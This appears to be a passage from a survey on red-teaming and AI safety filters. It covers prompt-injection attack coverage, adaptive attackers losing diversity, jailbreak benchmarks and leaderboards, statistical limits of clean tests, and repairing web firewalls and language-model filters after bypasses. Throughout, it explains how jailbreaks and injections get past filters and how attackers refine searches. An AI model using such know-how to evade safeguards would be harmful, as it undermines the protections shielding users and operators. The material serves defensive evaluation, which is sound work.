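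Percentage differences in coverage are especially easy to misread when the target is robust, because few attacks succeed. Damianakis and Psounis report that AutoPI covered between 25% and 400% more classes than its rivals against Claude Haiku 5.5. AutoPI covered five classes and the others covered four, two and one, with only four to six successes per attacker. On another small benchmark, where each attacker had eight successes, PIMiner covered more techniques than AutoPI (16.9 against 8.8), largely because each of PIMiner's attacks combined several.

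Damianakis and Psounis also explain why missing classes matter even when an attacker adapts well. A system is only as robust as its weakest class, so the share of scenarios it survives satisfies:

lowest survival rate among the classes tested ≥ lowest survival rate among all classes

The two sides are equal only if the test includes a weakest class. In a cited result from Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently did not exploit it fully.

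Two other projects found the same conflict. Damianakis and Psounis report that when the agent tester ASPIRE concentrated on attacks that had already worked, it succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. When it only explored, it succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81. Among the defences ASPIRE tested, PI-Guard lowered the success rate most but removed fewer of the distinct vulnerabilities than MELON did (12.5% against 18.8%).

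In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), a search that rewarded variety found fewer failures than one that did not, but it found a wider range of failure types on all five applications tested.

*SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), which introduced the taxonomy, proposes that red-teamers count the classes of attack they have tried instead of the number of prompts. It presents this as an implication of the taxonomy and does not test whether counting classes makes red-teaming more efficient.

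### Attackers that narrow as they improve

An attacker trained only to succeed may produce less varied attacks as training goes on. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tried to reproduce an earlier report of this effect. He trained two open models against each other, with Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker and Phi-4-mini as the defender. The defender was a language model with no separate filter.

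Each round had two updates of the attacker and one of the defender. The attacker's reward depended only on whether a classifier judged the attack successful. To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. He converted the attacks to embeddings and calculated the average distance between attacks on the same request. He then compared the total with that of the untrained attacker:

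diversity retained = sum of average distances after training / sum of average distances before training

A value of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as before, and 0.75 means that a quarter of the spread has gone. Before training began, Tava decided to count a run as having lost diversity only if the value and its whole 95% confidence interval were below 0.75 while the attacker remained effective. He measured success against the original, untrained defender, so that the defender's own training would not affect the results. The table gives the figures for three runs:

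| Round | Diversity retained | First attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 4%, 0%, 0% |
| 4 | 1.08, 0.84, 0.79 | 42%, 4%, 35% |
| 8 | 0.67, 0.77, 0.79 | 92%, 38%, 58% |
| 12 | 0.63, 0.61, 0.63 | 85%, 58%, 77% |

By round 12 all three runs met the criterion. The attackers had lost 37% to 39% of their original diversity and had become far more successful. In two of the runs, diversity rose well above its starting level during the first few updates before it fell, so an early check could have given no sign of the later decline.

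Part of the loss in diversity may come from the length of the attacks. The attacks grew longer during training, to about twice their original length in two runs, and longer attacks on the same request tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the attackers retained 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72 of their diversity. All three confidence intervals extended above 0.75 but stayed below 1, so there was still a loss, though perhaps a smaller one.

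Tava also sorted successful attacks into seven strategy families. One family grew from 14% of the successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. At the final update, it accounted for 79% of the successes in the first run but only 32% in the third, though both runs had lost almost the same amount of spread. Embedding distances and strategy labels evidently measure different things.

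The experiment has some limits. Tava decided to stop at round 12 after seeing low recent values, which can make the confidence intervals look better than they should. The three runs used the same 26 requests. The experiment also lacked a comparison with an attacker trained against a fixed defender, so the results do not show that training the two models together caused the narrowing.

Even so, the results are a reason to interpret an adaptive attacker's success rate with caution. A rise from 4% to 85% can mean that the attacker has become more reliable at a few approaches, not that it has found more weaknesses. If the owner then blocks those approaches, the rate may fall sharply while the approaches the attacker abandoned go untested. Firewall testers face the same trade-off, as ML-Driven's deep variant found fewer bypass patterns than its adaptive one.

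### Do the standard benchmarks cover the known attacks?

Using a fixed benchmark avoids the narrowing that comes with training, but coverage then depends on which attacks its creators chose. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (May 2026), Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues checked how much of the published range of attacks the main benchmarks include. They extracted 2,521 distinct attacks from 932 papers and organised them into a taxonomy of 507 attack types, including 106 that they added themselves because no paper in the collection mentioned them.

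They then placed the 507 types in a matrix of 24 cells. The rows are four aims an attacker might have, and the columns are six kinds of technique, defined by the layer of defence that each one gets round. They also mapped three benchmarks onto the matrix by reading their documentation. HarmBench (H) tests whether models produce harmful text, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo (both A) test prompt injection against agents. The numbers count attack types:

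| Aim | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images and audio | Outside data | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78 (H) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H) | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacked tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (A) | 0 |
| Stolen information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (A) | 13 |
| Disrupted service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The three benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells, or 25%. HarmBench covers two of its four cells only partly, and excluding those two lowers the share to 17%. Three more benchmarks, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, added no new cells. None of the six benchmarks tests for attacks that disrupt a service, for instance by making the model use enormous amounts of computing power.

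In Iyer and colleagues' matrix of the three main benchmarks, the two agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, cover the same two cells, and HarmBench shares no cells with either. Iyer and colleagues therefore contradict their own matrix when they write that the three have no overlapping cells.

The 25% figure weights every cell equally, although one cell contains 125 attack types and another contains one. The covered cells contain about 80% of the taxonomy's attack types. Iyer and colleagues prefer the lower figure because the higher one favors benchmarks that test what researchers already study most. This is reasonable if the aim is to find neglected threats. Neither figure, however, measures the share of attack types that the benchmarks test. HarmBench, for example, has 18 attack methods, but its four cells contain 364 types.

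The boundaries between cells are also uncertain. When a second language model reclassified a sample of 200 attacks, it put about a fifth of them in a different cell. One of the six covered cells, stealing information through outside data, contains no attack types, although two benchmarks test for it.

Which cells should count toward the total depends on the system under test. Several attacks in the last column require access to the model's internal workings, which an outside tester does not have. Leaving out that column raises the benchmarks' coverage to six of 20 cells, or 30%, even though the tests are the same.

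A cell can also count as covered after only a weak test. In Damianakis and Psounis's experiments on Qwen3.6-35B, AgentDojo's fixed attack broke 10.4% of the scenarios with one attempt at each. Climbing the Hill, with up to 41 attempts, broke 84.1% of the same scenarios. Both tests would cover the same cells in Iyer and colleagues' matrix.

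## How well do language-model filters score, and what can a score guarantee?

In BELLS-O, Waibl and colleagues send text directly to each filter instead of testing a whole model. They already know which texts are harmful, so they can score the verdicts without a judge model. They also record how long each filter takes and what it costs.

### Thirty-three filters on the same prompts

Some of the 33 systems, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are specialised filters trained to detect harmful text. The others are general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Waibl and colleagues instructed to act as filters.

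The main test set has 300 harmless requests and 1,100 harmful ones, 100 in each of 11 categories. Waibl and colleagues wrote some of the requests, took others from existing collections and generated the rest with a language model. They left out borderline cases. A second set, for output filters, has 1,300 requests with replies written by a model. To test jailbreak detection, they applied 13 known techniques to 720 of the requests, which gave 6,406 prompts, and added prompts from another tool and from public collections.

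The table shows some of the filters with the highest detection rates on each task. Costs are for processing one prompt at a time.

| Task | Filter | Type | Harmful inputs detected | Harmless inputs flagged | Delay | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.129 |
| Requests | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | $0.064 |
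| Requests | Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 s | $0.029 |
| Replies | Ministral 3B | General | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 s | $0.014 |
| Replies | Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s | $0.086 |
| Replies | GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s | $0.950 |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
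| Prompt injection | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 s | $0.019 |

On plain requests and replies, the best filters of each type detected about the same share of harmful text. The typical specialised filter was about five times as fast.

The two types of filter performed differently on jailbreaks. Lakera Guard detected the most jailbreaks, but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless prompts. GPT-5.2 detected 90.5% of jailbreaks and flagged 15.9% of harmless prompts. The harmless prompts were mostly innocent requests to which Waibl and colleagues had applied the same jailbreak techniques, and they counted any flag on these prompts as an error. An owner who wants to block every attempt to bypass the safeguards, whatever the request, might count many of those flags as correct.

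The averages also hide a large weakness on one of the 13 techniques. Its median detection rate was 11.6%, and 17 of the 19 filters tested on it detected less than half of the prompts. Newer or larger general models rarely detected more jailbreaks than others in the same family, though they flagged fewer harmless prompts in five of six comparisons.

Waibl and colleagues found that a filter's score can depend on which model wrote the test requests. In their first run, Ministral 3B detected about 97% of harmful requests, far ahead of the other filters. A model from the same family, Mistral, had written the synthetic requests. After other models paraphrased those requests, Ministral's score fell to 94%, while no other filter's score changed much.

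BELLS-O does not cover agents, real traffic, attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, or prompts optimised against a particular target. Its jailbreak figures come from a single run. The general models detected at most 69.2% of prompt injections, but they were instructed to look for harm, not injection, so better instructions might raise that figure. BELLS-O also leaves out Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, because other companies cannot install them in their products.

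### Anthropic's tests of its own classifiers

Most of the evidence on those classifiers comes from Anthropic. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% and increased computation by 23.7%. It also reports that participants in a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works on many different requests, so it is more useful to an attacker than a prompt that works on only one.

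The first generation's best figures come from two different versions. According to Anthropic's February 2025 announcement, human testers spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype that refused too many harmless requests. The 0.38-point rise in refusals came from an updated version, which Anthropic claims is similarly robust based on tests with synthetic attacks.

For the second generation, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four systems in turn. Each tester looked for one attack that would draw detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk find if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

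| System | Attempts | High-risk finds | Finds per 100,000 attempts | Production requests refused | Computing cost, relative to first system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

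Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found an attack that got all eight questions answered at half the detail. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that it is the most robust of the four.

The counts are too small to rank it above the two-stage classifier. At the two-stage classifier's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 finds on average, with a 48% chance of one or none. Even at the first system's rate, that chance would be about 12%. These calculations assume that the attempts were independent, but testers learn from earlier failures. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests.

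The reduction in computation is much clearer than the improvement in refusals, which depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refused slightly more requests than the two-stage classifier did.

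### Tests by outsiders

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long an expert needs to defeat a system's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tried. For biological misuse, this took 10 minutes of expert work on one leading model and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. A publicly known weakness was enough for the first model, but the second required a new attack.

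AISI also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, with ability accounting for about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort developers put into them, and reports that the same model can be well defended against biological misuse and poorly defended in other areas.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same attacks on four companies' models in July 2026 for the *AI Security Leaderboard*. Its researchers built 1,000 attacks by combining known techniques at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for another 500. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in any one of five subjects.

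| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. The ranking counts only successful attacks, not wrongful refusals.

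*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) cautions that a score of zero does not guarantee safety. The test excluded every method that adapts to the target's responses, as guided search does. Errors by the automatic evaluators also make the zeros for biology less reliable. If the evaluators missed a third of true biology jailbreaks on every model, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would be recorded as succeeding on about 48, fewer than the 54 needed to count as universal.

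A zero also applies only to the version tested. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 over a cybersecurity jailbreak. It lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, after a fix, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

### No bypass in 3,000 attempts

Suppose a tester makes 3,000 attempts against a filter and none gets through. If each attempt independently has a chance p of success, the chance of this result is:

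(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

When p is 0.1%, this comes to about 5%. Any higher p would make a clean result even less likely, so 0.1% is the 95% upper limit on the chance of a bypass per attempt. For n attempts without a bypass, the limit is:

upper limit ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A Good-Turing estimate from the same bypass record would be zero, so the limit is more cautious.

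If the true bypass rate were at the 0.1% limit, someone who made 1,000 more attempts of the same kind would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million attempts without a bypass. No number of random attempts brings the limit to zero, so random testing cannot prove that no bypass exists.

In BELLS-O, Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless requests, so the same formula gives an upper limit of 1% on how often it flags requests like those. That limit is 20 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's final system on real traffic. Waibl and colleagues ran the test five times, but repeating the same 300 requests provides little information about other requests.

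FAR.AI's test of 1,000 random attacks puts an upper limit of 0.3% on the share of such attacks that are universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if the evaluators missed no universal attacks. The attacks were drawn from more than 100 million possible combinations. If the sample is representative, those combinations could still include about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

The bound holds only if the attempts are independent. If the tester produced the 3,000 prompts by filling in 30 templates, and the filter treats all prompts from one template alike, the test contains only 30 independent attempts and the bound is about 10%.

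Like a Good-Turing estimate, it also applies only to attempts drawn in the same way. For example, in 569,000 attempts on Anthropic's two-stage classifier, no one in the paid programme found an attack that drew nearly full detail on all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and considerable effort.

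### When a clean result is strong evidence

A clean result can still be strong evidence if the danger is common enough for the test to find. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should shift someone's belief between two possibilities. In one, harmful replies occur at rate p. In the other, they occur at half that rate. A clean result in n attempts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by:

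((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ

A tester might start out thinking that a filter is equally likely to have a failure rate of p or p/2. If a test with the 520 requests in AdvBench finds no failures, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7% when p is 1%, but only to about 44% when p is 0.1%. The test is therefore informative about common failures and nearly useless for rare ones. Even 100,000 attempts without a failure cannot halve the odds of the higher rate if p is below about 0.0014%. Kaur argues that in that case developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

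A more skilful attack can make each attempt more informative. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that would succeed against 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. If it fails once, the odds that the system is weak fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts, a tester would need about 4,400 clean results to reduce the odds that the harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by the same factor. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of strong systems, its failure reduces the odds that the system is weak by only a third. These rates are illustrative, and a tester would have to estimate them for a real attack.

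FAR.AI's zeros deserve some weight because the same attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two other models, so they can expose weak safeguards. If they had failed on all four models, the result might have meant only that the attacks were poor.

### Certifying a region

A mathematical proof could in principle cover inputs that nobody has tried. Researchers can try to prove that no small change to any pixel alters an image classifier's verdict. Text has no equally natural measure of a small change, because replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

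*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) therefore works with the classifier's internal representation of a prompt. A classifier built on a language model first converts a prompt into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Its last layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold, the classifier labels the prompt harmful.

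Their method, from May 2026, has four steps:

1. Feed known harmful prompts to the classifier and record the point for each.
2. Draw a box around the points, rotated to fit them closely.
3. Find the lowest score that the last layer could give to any point in the box.
4. Compare that score with the threshold.

The third step needs no search. The final conversion never changes the order of the totals, so the lowest total also gives the lowest score. If each coordinate i can range from lᵢ to uᵢ and has weight wᵢ, the lowest total is:

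lowest total = sum of the smaller of wᵢlᵢ and wᵢuᵢ, plus a constant

For example, suppose a classifier has weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of zero, and the box spans 1 to 3 in the first coordinate and 0 to 1 in the second. The lowest total in the box is 2 − 1 = 1, at the corner (1, 1), which converts to a score of 0.73. If the threshold is 0.5, this one calculation proves that the classifier would label every point in the box harmful.

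Now suppose one more harmful prompt extends the box, so that the first coordinate starts at 0.2. The lowest total becomes 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, which converts to a score of 0.35. The box now contains a region where the classifier would label a point harmless.

Kezins and colleagues applied the method to three classifiers they had trained themselves, built on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 10,000 toxic texts to define the boxes. All three classifiers had holes at both thresholds they tried, whether they drew one large box or several smaller ones.

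A hole in the box may not match any prompt that someone could write, because the box includes empty space between the known points and Kezins and colleagues cannot convert a point back into text. They therefore checked the original toxic texts and found that each classifier scored some of them at 0.07 or less, well below its thresholds. The holes therefore included real errors, but an ordinary test on those texts would also have found them. The single large box must contain every text used to draw it, so one missed text guarantees a hole.

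A smaller test can miss such errors. The Llama classifier had detected all 100 toxic texts in an earlier test, but by the zero-failure bound, that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 3%, or 300 of the 10,000 texts.

A box without holes would prove only that the last layer labels every point inside it harmful. New harmful prompts may fall outside the box, and for Llama, a single box contained only 23% of the held-back toxic texts. The guarantee would not cover kinds of harm missing from the original texts, such as advice on weapons.

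Kezins and colleagues also tried a weaker guarantee, fitting a probability distribution to the points and calculating what share of it lay above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, that share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These percentages describe the fitted distribution, and an attacker has no reason to choose prompts that follow it.

BERT reached 100% at a lower threshold, but its reported accuracy implies that it then flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts, up from 6.

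A black-box tester cannot do either calculation, because both require the last layer's weights, the exact threshold and the internal point for every harmful prompt. A vendor could run the check on its own filter, and so could anyone who has downloaded a filter with public weights and a last layer of this kind.

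## What do defenders do with the bypasses they find?

A bypass shows that a filter has a hole, but not how large the hole is. If the owner blocks only the exact string, an attacker can get through with a small change, such as replacing `1=1` with the equivalent `"a"="a"`. But a rule that is too broad blocks innocent requests. A rule against single quotes, for example, would block anyone who enters the surname O'Reilly. An owner who has only one bypass must guess which part of it to block. Several hundred similar bypasses let the owner find the parts they share and check how often those parts appear in legitimate requests.

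### Choosing rules that spare legitimate requests

Appelt, Panichella and Briand (2017) automated this check in *Automatically Repairing Web Application Firewalls Based on Successful SQL Injection Attacks*. Their program starts with the bypasses that ML-Driven finds and the path conditions it learns from them. Each path condition yields a pattern that blocks any request containing certain slices. Dropping a slice makes a pattern broader, so it may block more attacks and more legitimate requests. The program chooses which slices to keep, then joins the patterns into one regular expression that blocks a request if any pattern matches.

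It judges each candidate by its detection rate on the known bypasses and its false-positive rate on legitimate requests.

Suppose an owner has 100 known bypasses and 1,000 legitimate requests, and is considering four patterns. These counts are invented:

| Slices a request must contain | Bypasses blocked | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 95 | 60 |
| s2 | 80 | 5 |
| s1 and s2 | 78 | 0 |
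| s3 | 70 | 10 |

The pattern based on s3 is worse than the one based on s2 on both measures, so the owner can discard it. None of the other three patterns is better than another on both measures, so the choice depends on the website. Appelt and colleagues argue that false alarms usually matter more than missed attacks. If the firewall misses an attack, the application's own checks may still stop it, but no later check can restore a payment that the firewall has wrongly blocked.

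There were too many combinations to try them all. One of their datasets had 84 path conditions, and even if each had only one slice to keep or drop, there would be 2⁸⁴ combinations (about 2 × 10²⁵). They therefore used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best candidates found so far.

They tested it on three operations of a banking application behind ModSecurity and four operations behind a financial company's own firewall. For each operation, the table shows the candidate with the fewest false alarms, next to the result of choosing slices at random:

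| Operation | Known bypasses | Blocked, genetic algorithm | Blocked, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModSecurity, make payment | 1,234 | 84.05% | 73.12% |
| ModSecurity, expire ticket | 1,127 | 54.61% | 42.64% |
| ModSecurity, simulate payment | 1,265 | 75.43% | 73.06% |
| Company firewall, operation 1 | 943 | 52.54% | 52.54% |
| Company firewall, operation 2 | 19,957 | 98.28% | 91.46% |
| Company firewall, operation 3 | 169 | 97.06% | 59.15% |
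| Company firewall, operation 4 | 11,462 | 98.16% | 84.91% |

The repaired rules blocked 1% of legitimate requests on the "expire ticket" operation and none on the other six. Appelt and colleagues suggest that good patterns are easier to find when there are more attacks to learn from. The two largest sets of bypasses fit that explanation, but operation 3 reached 97% with only 169. Similarity among the bypasses may matter as much as their number.

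All of these figures come from requests that the program had used to choose its rules. The researchers also tested the company firewall's new rules on 222 bypasses from SqlMap and 575 legitimate requests that the program had not used. The rules blocked 203 of the bypasses, or 91%, but the false-positive rate rose from zero for all four operations to between 0.86% and 1.91%. At a company that processes several thousand transactions a day, that could block dozens of customers wrongly. The 91% may also overstate the rules' effectiveness, because ML-Driven's grammar drew partly on SqlMap's attacks.

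A search took about an hour on one processor core, so an owner could repeat it daily. The financial company adopted the method for its own checks. The program can only add rules, so it cannot correct an existing rule that blocks legitimate requests.

### Signatures from clusters

RAT clusters payloads to find bypasses. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *WAFBOOSTER*, use clustering afterwards, to write rules against the bypasses their tool has found. The tool works in four steps:

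1. Score each token in a bypass by whether removing or changing it affects the firewall's verdict.
2. Group the high-scoring tokens by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into another.
3. Find the sequence of characters that the members of each group have in common.
4. Turn the shared sequences into a simple regular expression and add it to the firewall's rules.

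In the third step, the tool favors unbroken sequences by adding 1 point for each matching character and subtracting 0.8 for each gap. In one of the paper's examples, two strings share both the unbroken word "from" and the letters of "select" scattered among other characters. "From" scores 4 and "select" scores 6 − 5 × 0.8 = 2, so the tool chooses "from".

Wu and colleagues tested eight firewalls against up to three types of attack each, for 17 combinations in all. On average, the firewalls rejected 21% of the altered attacks before the repair and 96% after it. The lowest figure after the repair was 89%.

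The starting figure is low partly because the tool had altered the attacks to get past these firewalls, which had rejected between 45% and 100% of the originals. Wu and colleagues do not state whether they kept the attacks in the final test separate from those used to write the signatures. If the two sets overlapped, the 96% is weak evidence of how well the signatures would work against new attacks.

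The researchers report no false rejections. But two of the firewalls had rejected about a third of the harmless requests before the repair, so this figure presumably counts only rejections caused by the new signatures. The harmless requests came from a public set generated automatically for an online shop and from the researchers' own servers, so they may not include everything real customers type.

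### Learning what to allow

*WAPP* (September 2026) describes a system that learns what legitimate input to each field of a website looks like, then writes rules that block everything else. A page number, for instance, should contain only digits. The system learns from live traffic and needs no examples of attacks.

WAPP's learned rules work well for fields that accept a narrow range of input. Its developers tried 11 attacks on a firewall running the OWASP rules at the lowest paranoia level, and five got through. They then sent those five to each of two fields that WAPP had learned, a page number and a search box that accepted only letters, digits and spaces. WAPP's rules blocked all ten requests and admitted two harmless ones. The sample is tiny, but the rules did not depend on recognising those attacks. They blocked each request because it contained characters that did not belong in the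 field.

Free text is much harder. By default, WAPP allows a punctuation mark in a field only if at least 90% of the observed values contain it. In one set of product comments, 73% contained a full stop and 47% a comma, so WAPP allowed neither and blocked the comment "Great product, arrived on time!" In a larger test, it blocked 39 of 50 legitimate comments.

Live traffic also contains attacks that the existing firewall has missed, and a system that learns from this traffic may treat them as normal. WAPP's developers tested this on a username field with its safeguards switched off. When attacks made up 0.5% of the training requests, the learned rule let through half of the test attacks on average, and at 1% it let through all of them.

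With the safeguards on, no test attack passed even when 10% of the training requests were attacks, but the rule then blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames. In a separate test with the punctuation threshold lowered from 90% to 10%, WAPP accepted all 43 legitimate usernames and blocked all 13 attacks. A lower threshold presumably also makes it easier for attackers to get their own characters accepted, but that test did not measure this.

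### Retraining a language-model filter

A chatbot's main input is free text, so its owner cannot simply forbid unusual characters. The owner usually fixes the filter by retraining it on the attacks it missed.

Filters need such repairs even if nobody targets them specifically. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They retrained it every week on recent prompts, using its own classifications as labels instead of new human ones. Over the whole period, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%.

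Weekly retraining worked because most jailbreaks changed gradually. If the detector labels a completely new kind of attack as harmless, it will then train on that wrong label, much as WAPP can train on missed attacks. Piet and colleagues therefore added a slower monitor that looks for prompts that make a model answer harmful questions. It missed more jailbreaks overall but caught some new kinds the detector had missed. They also assumed, optimistically, that attackers do not adapt to the detector.

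Defenders who have found only one bypass can generate similar ones. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave a language model one successful example of each of six jailbreak types and had it write 1,000 imitations per type. They retrained an input filter on the imitations and harmless prompts. The attack success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks of the same types and by 93.6% for variants the filter had not seen.

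They also had a language model write regular expressions from the same examples. These worked well on attacks of the same type but lost much more of their effect on the variants. All the methods they tried increased refusals of harmless prompts, and retraining the filter increased them least. That comparison is somewhat biased towards retraining, because the harmless prompts used for training and testing came from the same collection.

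### A repair in 16 hours

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor updates a filter that its customers already use. When staff confirm a new threat, they collect at least 30 examples of it. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. If the threat is a new subject, such as help with gambling, the harmless half covers the same subject, for instance with text that discourages gambling. Otherwise the filter could learn to block any mention of the subject.

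The current filter classifies each new example eight times. The system keeps all the examples the filter gets wrong or is unsure about, and a sample of the easy ones. It then trains a new filter on these and the examples kept from earlier rounds, so that the new filter still catches old threats.

The company measures the result with the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are harmful:

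F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

The system releases the new filter only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. A repair takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the old manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on the other, an attack in a language for which the models could not write good training examples.

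Retraining can reduce wrongful blocks as well as missed attacks. The table shows two of the threats, with the original filter before any repairs and the version released after that threat's own round:

| Threat | Harmful inputs detected, before | After | Harmless inputs flagged, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.58% | 98.88% | 17.79% | 1.50% |
| A new style of jailbreak | 97.38% | 97.70% | 66.87% | 1.71% |

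The original filter detected nearly all jailbreaks in the new style, but only because it blocked most prompts written that way, including harmless ones. The repaired filter still wrongly flagged more than 1% of the harmless test inputs. Those inputs resembled attacks, so the rate on ordinary traffic is probably lower.

### How far a fix reaches

Ming and colleagues also tested the final filter on published attacks that use the same three jailbreak styles it had learned from live traffic. It scored between 92 and 97, so it had generalized beyond the wording of the original examples. But repairs for one threat did little for others. The first five rounds raised the filter's score on the sixth threat only from 58 to 69, and the round devoted to that threat raised it to 97.

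Training on some types of attack can help a filter detect other types better when they leave similar traces in the text. *AgentRedBench* (2026) tests a filter for agents connected to workplace services. When trained on any two of the three attack types, the filter detected 82% to 89% of attacks of the remaining type. It detected 99.2% of attacks when its training had included the attack types but not the services involved.

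A defender who tests a repair on near-copies of the attacks that prompted it can easily overestimate this kind of transfer. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system that keeps all variants from one attack campaign together in either the development set or the test set. The system uses only the held-out examples to decide whether to accept a proposed change, and the program that proposes changes cannot approve them or alter the labels.

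Some bypasses expose a design weakness that more training examples may not fix. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) distinguishes adjusting a classifier, which often takes 1 to 10 days, from developing a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months. The choice depends partly on how widely known the jailbreak is, how much it can extract and how the fix would affect legitimate users. Anthropic looks for jailbreaks by running slower, more capable classifiers on past traffic, paying outside firms to watch public forums and black markets, and offering rewards of $1,500 to $26,000.

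Its exchange classifier was a repair of the second kind. Cunningham and colleagues built it after finding attacks that got past separate input and output filters. Testers had found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight test questions against the older design, after an average of 27 hours each, but found only one against the new design, after 100 hours.

### Watching for the search

A defender can also respond to the search for a bypass, because searching usually produces many failed attempts. In Anthropic's public challenge on an early version of its classifiers, 339 people got past the filter on the first of eight questions, but only four answered all eight. Anthropic estimated that those four needed at least 33 hours each, even with feedback on the quality of their answers. David C recommends logging a model's failed attempts to use its tools, since attackers will probably need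 to refine an attack before it works.

An ordinary filter judges every input separately. A stateful filter also uses a record of earlier inputs, and *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) defines it with two equations:

verdict on input t = C(input t, record before t)

record after t = U(record before t, input t)

Here C is the classifier and U is the rule for updating the record. The same prompt can therefore pass for one user and fail for another who has just sent fifty similar ones.

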